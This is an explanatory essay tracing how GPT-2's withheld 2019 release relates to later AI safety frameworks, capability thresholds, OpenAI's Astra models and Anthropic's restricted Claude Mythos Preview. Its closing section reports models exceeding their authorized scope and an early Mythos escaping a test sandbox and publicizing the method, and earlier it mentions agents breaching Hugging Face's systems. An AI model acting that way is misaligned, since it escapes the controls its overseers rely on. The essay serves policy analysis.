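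Anthropic published the first prominent set of such rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter controls on use.

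Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to give warning before a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model crossed a threshold before the matching protections were ready.

Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone had suggested borrowing from biosafety levels in a July 2019 paper that discussed GPT-2. The similarity suggests that Anthropic may have got the idea from the GPT-2 debate, but it doesn't prove this, because biosafety is an obvious model for anyone worried about dangerous research.

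The policy had its first major effect in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the third level for biological and chemical weapons. It released the model anyway, with filters against questions about such weapons and tighter security for the weights. OpenAI had no comparable option in 2019, because anyone who downloaded GPT-2's weights could have removed a filter.

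Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the argument that withholding GPT-2 was pointless once others could copy it, since a pause achieves less if a rival carries on. But because the company can rewrite its rules when they become hard to keep, the original promise gave outsiders less assurance than it suggested.

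### OpenAI's framework, and how GPT-2 would have scored

OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. OpenAI called its definitions of the levels "speculative" and expected to revise them.

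Persuasion was the category closest to OpenAI's fears about GPT-2:

| Risk level | What the model could do | Consequence if safeguards did not lower the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Release allowed |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Release allowed |
| High | Persuade as well as someone able to change opinion across a whole country | No release |
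| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | No release or further development |

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, GPT-2 would probably have scored low, or at most medium. Its news stories did not change readers' views on immigration in the Cornell experiments, and nothing in those results suggests the model could sway a country. So if OpenAI had applied these rules in February 2019 and run the necessary tests, it could have published the full model at once.

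By April 2025, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in this way. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit this definition and said it would address the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed to OpenAI's earlier description of critical persuasion and argued that a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could surely do severe damage.

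In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. That framework covers "harmful manipulation", so persuasion is partly covered again, but the main framework no longer tracks the danger that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2.

The 2025 version has two main thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The decision follows several steps:

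1. OpenAI runs automated tests, with scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for closer study, such as tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on the safeguards and how well they work.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
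5. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The group bases its decision on both the automated scores and what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". This is sensible, since a test can be flawed, but it could let a company explain away an inconvenient result.

OpenAI also wrote a rule for a problem it had faced in 2019, when other developers published models similar to the one it was withholding. The rule allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI had used similar reasoning in November 2019, but without these conditions.

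### Testing the worst version before release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and the smaller about 21 billion. In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had delayed the release for more safety tests.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may look safe until somebody fine-tunes the refusals away. The 2025 framework therefore suggests including fine-tuning when testing any model whose weights OpenAI plans to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

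For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained the model on these tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let it browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in which it had to break into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

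The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not greatly advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The Middlebury Institute had done something similar in 2019 when its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. The tests differ most in how they fed into the decision:

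| | Middlebury and GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI and gpt-oss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the fine-tuning | An outside partner | OpenAI staff |
| Aim | Imitate four extremist ideologies | Maximize dangerous ability in biology and hacking |
| Measure | Vocabulary and grouping of passages by topic | Scores on tests of dangerous tasks, compared with other models |
| Result that would have counted against release | None specified | Reaching the High threshold |
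| Result | GPT-2 picked up each ideology's language | Still weaker than o3 |
| Decision | Release | Release |

OpenAI released GPT-2 after a worrying result. In 2025 it released gpt-oss after a reassuring one, and this time it could say what result would have been worrying. However, OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss and also designed and ran the test, although outside experts reviewed its methods. Other people may since have found better ways to fine-tune the model, and OpenAI itself treats any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do. The test also did not cover propaganda, which Middlebury had studied.

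### The first model over the Critical line

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

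Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on the second test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

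These results are much stronger evidence of danger than the samples OpenAI had in February 2019. They still come mostly from OpenAI, but the maker of a piece of software can confirm a newly discovered flaw in it. There was no similarly objective way to confirm that a fake news story was too convincing.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused only certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for later versions of Astra until 28 August. Because OpenAI did not formally designate Astra as Critical until 1 September, it could argue that it had the safeguards in place by the time the rule applied. But it had suspected for weeks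 that Astra might qualify, and a rule that applies only after a formal finding gives a company a reason to delay the finding.

OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra using the 2025 definition.

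OpenAI released Astra even though it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, added monitoring that could stop unauthorized actions, and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

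| | GPT-2, 2019 | Anthropic's policy, 2023 version | OpenAI's framework and Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff alarm at the model's writing | An ability defined in advance, such as substantially helping someone cause a catastrophe | The ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |
| Evidence | Sample texts, with studies of readers later | Tests repeated as training progressed | Benchmarks and attacks led by experts |
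| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic, with its board approving changes to the policy | OpenAI's leaders, with an internal advisory group and a board committee |
| What is restricted | Weights of the larger models, most of the data, and the training code | Training and release, until protections are ready | Some training, then access to the most advanced hacking abilities |
| Condition for release | None in February; later, a list of factors without weights | Protections that match the model's safety level | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

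The trigger and the evidence changed most between 2019 and 2026. Outsiders can now compare a model's test results with a published definition, but the companies still judge their own models. A threshold determines when a company must have safeguards. Someone still has to decide whether those safeguards are good enough, because "sufficiently minimize" doesn't set a number. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what percentage would have been too low for release.

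### New rules in late 2026

OpenAI then added checks at earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The aim is a "safety case", a structured argument supported by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. It was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

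Staged release returned in a different form on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had given this specialized hacking model to a small group of vetted customers and would extend access to all approved security testers in the same program over the following weeks. OpenAI was now releasing one model to successively larger groups, whereas in 2019 it had released a series of larger models to everyone. It could still cut off a customer who misused the model.

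On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds for the whole industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that common standards are meant to keep cautious companies from losing ground to their rivals. The same coordination problem arose in 2019, when OpenAI's caution did not bind other laboratories.

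OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, the measure of text prediction it had reported for GPT-2. But a better overall score does not show which dangerous abilities a model has learned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by the Greek outlet InfoCom. Outsiders also could not verify the figures OpenAI published. The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits.

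### How much of this came from GPT-2?

The best evidence that GPT-2's release influenced later threshold policies is that some of the same people worked on both. Jack Clark, who defended the GPT-2 decision to Congress, and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which published its scaling policy in 2023. Miles Brundage worked on the GPT-2 release and stayed at OpenAI as a senior policy researcher until 2024. Irene Solaiman moved to Hugging Face and wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes a range of options between fully closed and fully open models, including staged release.

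But these careers don't prove that GPT-2 gave anyone the idea of thresholds. Clark, Amodei and Brundage had all contributed to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018, a year before the GPT-2 announcement. Their existing worries about misuse could have led separately to the GPT-2 decision and the later policies.

In the introduction to its 2023 framework, OpenAI credited its experience of releasing models, linking to its account of how people had misused GPT-3, and recognized other organizations for publishing responsible scaling policies. In notes to the 2025 version, OpenAI credited Anthropic's policy for its system of reports and Meta's framework for some of its criteria. Governments also encouraged such rules. A UK government paper, published before an international AI safety summit in 2023, described how companies could set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to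 pause.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of an approach it no longer followed, which was to treat a system with more caution than its apparent power justified. It said it now preferred to learn by releasing models gradually. Brundage, who had left the company, objected publicly that this rewrote history. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each step, so the episode anticipated the later approach. The 2019 record mostly supports him, although OpenAI announced the gradual plan only in May, three months after withholding the model.

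The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that the industry discarded the GPT-2 precedent and, instead of withholding models, tested them, added safeguards and released them until Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The releases of Claude Opus 4 and Astra fit this description. But the article overlooks that leading companies made it routine to withhold model weights, even as they gave users access to the models. OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4, and it could add enforceable safeguards to those models largely because customers used them on servers it controlled.

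GPT-2 therefore seems to have influenced how companies release models more than it led them to set thresholds. It gave OpenAI practice in releasing a model gradually and sharing it under restrictions, and OpenAI later did both again. Thresholds required a way to test for a specific dangerous ability, which OpenAI lacked in 2019. Companies would probably have adopted thresholds without GPT-2 once models began to help with hacking and biology.

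## Does GPT-2's harmless release show that later warnings are false alarms?

GPT-2's harmless release is a good reason to ask for evidence when a developer calls a model dangerous, but not to dismiss the evidence the developer gives. The argument for dismissal is that a laboratory warned that its model was too dangerous to publish, published it nine months later, and nothing happened, so the next laboratory to issue such a warning is probably wrong or boasting. The comparison with GPT-2 came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

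### What a quiet outcome can prove

A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never arrives. Suppose a developer delays a release whenever there is a 10% chance of serious harm, and always gets the odds right. On average, nine of every ten delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. Critics will be able to list nine false alarms, although the developer has made no mistake. Whether the delays made sense depends on the stakes:

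a delay is worthwhile if chance of harm × harm the delay would prevent > cost of the delay

The drawbacks and possible benefits of delaying GPT-2's release were both fairly small. The delay inconvenienced researchers for some months, and it could prevent only harm that would have happened before somebody else published a similar model. We can't tell which was larger in February 2019 just from the fact that no harm followed.

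OpenAI had also hedged its warning by writing that it was not sure the decision was right. GPT-2's harmless release therefore doesn't refute the warning, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast that it might rain. But OpenAI gave no probability, so no outcome could have proved it wrong, and its warning deserves less weight for that reason.

The most likely reason nobody saw serious harm is that GPT-2 was too weak to do much, as the Cornell experiments on persuasion suggested. The delay is less likely to have prevented harm by giving people time to prepare, since detectors were still unreliable when the full model came out.

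Some harm probably went unnoticed, and OpenAI may have looked for the wrong kinds of harm, as it later found it had with GPT-3. But deception widespread enough to justify the 2019 headlines would have been hard to miss.

If GPT-2 was harmless because it was weak, OpenAI overestimated it, and that mistake has little bearing on whether a much stronger model is dangerous. It is more relevant to judging the people involved, since several of Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI at the time, as Gizmodo pointed out in its report on Mythos. People who have warned too early once may do it again, so it is fair to examine their next warning closely.

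### OpenAI's second thoughts about GPT-2

OpenAI gave the false-alarm argument some support in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. If it comes in a sudden jump, developers can only practice for it, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning how people use the current one. OpenAI said it now held the second view and called the resulting policy iterative deployment.

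OpenAI seems to have revised the passage soon after publishing it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version that called the caution "disproportionate" and said OpenAI "didn't release the model". The current text says, more accurately, that OpenAI "initially" didn't release it.

Miles Brundage, who thought the GPT-2 release already fitted iterative deployment, also rejected OpenAI's explanation for the caution. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

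OpenAI did treat GPT-2 partly as practice, but a person can want to practice early without expecting a sudden jump. One employee, whom Toby Shevlane calls Cameron, just thought that norms take years to change.

Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the passage implied that people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and that otherwise a company should "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

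The rest of OpenAI's statement is more cautious than he suggests. In it, OpenAI recommends acting "before risks fully materialize" and raises the possibility of limiting some future models to trusted users. But GPT-2 is the statement's only example of holding a model back, and OpenAI presents that decision as excessive. The statement would have given little support to an employee who wanted to delay a later model on incomplete evidence.

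Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment but thought OpenAI was learning the wrong lesson. The concerns about GPT-2 "look silly now, but that's hindsight", he wrote, because in February 2019 nobody knew what people would do with it. He argued that gradual release is useful only if a developer also uses it to work out when to stop. He suggested that OpenAI could still turn GPT-2 off, but it could not recall weights that people had downloaded and could only decline to publish the next larger version.

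Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only a little from the last. He doubted that this would hold for OpenAI's future systems. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not do at all, experience with the predecessor won't reveal much about the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* went further, arguing that uncertainty about whether superintelligence would kill everyone is a reason to wait rather than build it and learn along the way.

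OpenAI's tone had changed by September 2026, when the company said in a published statement that the time "calls for extreme caution" and that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made Mythos available for internal review in February 2026. According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which summarizes a Bloomberg article, Nicholas Carlini, whose job at Anthropic is to find out whether hackers could use its models, tried it on his laptop while at a wedding in Bali and was astonished by what it could do. Seven years earlier, GPT-2's fake news had startled Cameron in an airport. Unlike Cameron, who could only show his colleagues some alarming text, Carlini and his colleagues could report flaws to the software's maintainers and see whether they agreed.

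On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through the project, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. These organizations were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

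| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Cheap, convincing fake text | More frequent and more destructive cyberattacks |
| Evidence before the decision | Sample texts and staff impressions | Thousands of reported flaws, and working attacks in tests |
| Outside confirmation | None at the announcement, then studies of readers over the following months | Fixes by software makers, and a UK government evaluation the same month |
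| Who got the full model first | Journalists, then four research partners | Organizations that could repair their own software |
| Ease of replication | A similar model was public after about six months | A rival's model came fairly close within about two months |
| What the public got | All the weights, after almost nine months | A newer model with its hacking abilities blocked, after nine weeks |

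### Was the evidence better this time?

Anthropic's evidence was much better than OpenAI's had been, partly because a software flaw is either there or not. Anthropic gave the example of a flaw that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison (2026), an outsider with no access to the model, checked part of this claim in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* by searching OpenBSD's public records. They included a repair from 25 March that fitted the description, surrounded by 27-year-old code.

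Most of the flaws had not been fixed yet, so Anthropic could not publish them. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once a flaw is fixed and the details are public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had already written them down in April. OpenAI had no similar way to prove in 2019 that its private evidence was real.

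The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model itself and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, averaged 16.

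The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He thought the model was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world.

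Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told the magazine that Anthropic's dramatic announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". Many of his colleagues thought the model was roughly what they had expected. He and Martin also suspected that security officials and vendors had reasons to exaggerate, because predicting a disaster rarely loses an organization money. GPT-2 had drawn the same criticism. Swire still advised every defender to take Mythos seriously, though he expected much less harm than the worst predictions described.

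Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was justified this time. He cited maintainers of widely used software who had recently begun receiving large numbers of accurate, AI-written reports of flaws. Their testimony is independent of Anthropic, but it also supports the skeptics, because the reports began before the Mythos announcement and other models were presumably finding many of the flaws.

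Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) tried to settle the question by separating the skill of finding a flaw from that of building a working attack that uses it. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of attack-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

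Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations were 262% above their 2025 level, but these organizations were also spending far more to look for them. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, although recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

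Anthropic's warning was partly overstated, but Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Nobody could have reached such a specific verdict on GPT-2 in 2019, because OpenAI's claims were too vague to test.

Nature's *Too dangerous to release* points out that researchers without access could not easily tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were well founded. The same was true of OpenAI's fears about GPT-2. But the article exaggerates the difference between the two models by saying that GPT-2 could complete only "rudimentary sentences". GPT-2 could write a whole news story, though not a reliable one. Understating its ability makes the 2019 decision look sillier and the 2026 decision more obvious.

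### What the chosen defenders did with their head start

OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2, while Anthropic's partners could fix the software that Mythos Preview attacked. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May.

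Repairs came more slowly. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model's ratings indicated. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

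These figures come from Anthropic, but they show what the delay was for and how far the work had got. They also show that a head start helps only as fast as people can write and install fixes. Finding flaws faster can leave maintainers with a longer list of unfixed ones.

Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nature that giving everyone access at once could have helped attackers first. Nature also mentioned reports that some people had already used Mythos without permission, despite the restriction. Anthropic still expected some income from the model, since it planned to charge participants once their free credits ran out. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join.

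### How long could Anthropic stay ahead?

Anthropic itself said in April that such abilities would soon spread, and in May that many companies would develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. Three days after the announcement, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that existing models might already pose the real risks. The UK institute's measurements also suggested that any lead would be short. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend.

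This resembles 2019, when students at Brown copied GPT-2 within months. But the students let anyone download their copy. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, instead restricted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model specialized for security work, which it offered only to vetted users a week after the Mythos announcement. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Nature she expected Mythos to be "the first in a series rather than a one-off". Restraint by the leading companies can still fail once an open-weight model catches up. In early 2026, such models trailed by about four months on average.

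### What followed

Anthropic released its first public model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that safeguards sent questions about hacking, and some about biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. Anthropic offered selected partners Mythos 5, a version without some of these safeguards.

Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed an export restriction on Mythos and Fable 5 that cut off all access to them. It lifted the restriction on 30 June. AEI, a Washington think tank, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. The US government had played no part in OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2.

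By October, Anthropic had replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. All three included its most capable models, with fewer restrictions on security work.

In November 2026, a series of failures disrupted Microsoft's email, US flights, banks and an internal network at the National Security Agency. In a post quoted in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth called the failures the start of a "vulnpocalypse". She thought AI was helping attackers find flaws faster than companies could fix them, though she accepted that faulty updates had probably caused most of the outages. CNews' *Дальше будет хуже* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times report, says US officials found no sign of hackers and attributes most of the failures to mistakes in installing security updates. Microsoft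 had published more than 1,400 fixes in October, about ten times its usual number.

Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only the NSA failure to AI, and Microsoft attributed its outage to a network upgrade unrelated to AI or security. The NSA had been repairing a flaw that someone had discovered with a lot of help from AI. If hurried repairs did cause some of the damage, the defensive work that Anthropic wanted to speed up carries its own risk.

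None of this yet proves Anthropic's April warning right or wrong. OpenAI eventually published the full GPT-2 model, so the lack of visible harm afterward was a real, if limited, test of its fears. Fable 5 is not a comparable test, because Anthropic had blocked the abilities it was worried about. If attackers never do much damage with a model like Mythos Preview, that alone may not show whether the danger was exaggerated or defenders fixed enough flaws in time.

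### When the worry is the model's own conduct

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 for a different reason than GPT-2. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The immediate problem was that the model acted without permission, rather than that spammers or hackers might misuse it.

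OpenAI had met a similar problem in July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI added new tests and closer monitoring before restoring limited access.

Mythos had shown some behavior of this kind too. The Decoder reported that an early version escaped from a restricted test environment and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. But Anthropic considered such risks manageable, and withheld the model mainly because it feared what attackers would do with it.

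GPT-2 offers almost no guidance here, since it could only continue a piece of text. Giving a model only to carefully chosen users, as OpenAI did in 2019 and Anthropic did in 2026, helps when the danger comes from users' intentions, but much less when the model may exceed an honest user's instructions. The false-alarm argument also applies less directly, because OpenAI was responding to things the model had already done in tests rather than predicting what strangers would do with it. Outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's account of those tests, whereas OpenBSD's developers could check a flaw themselves.
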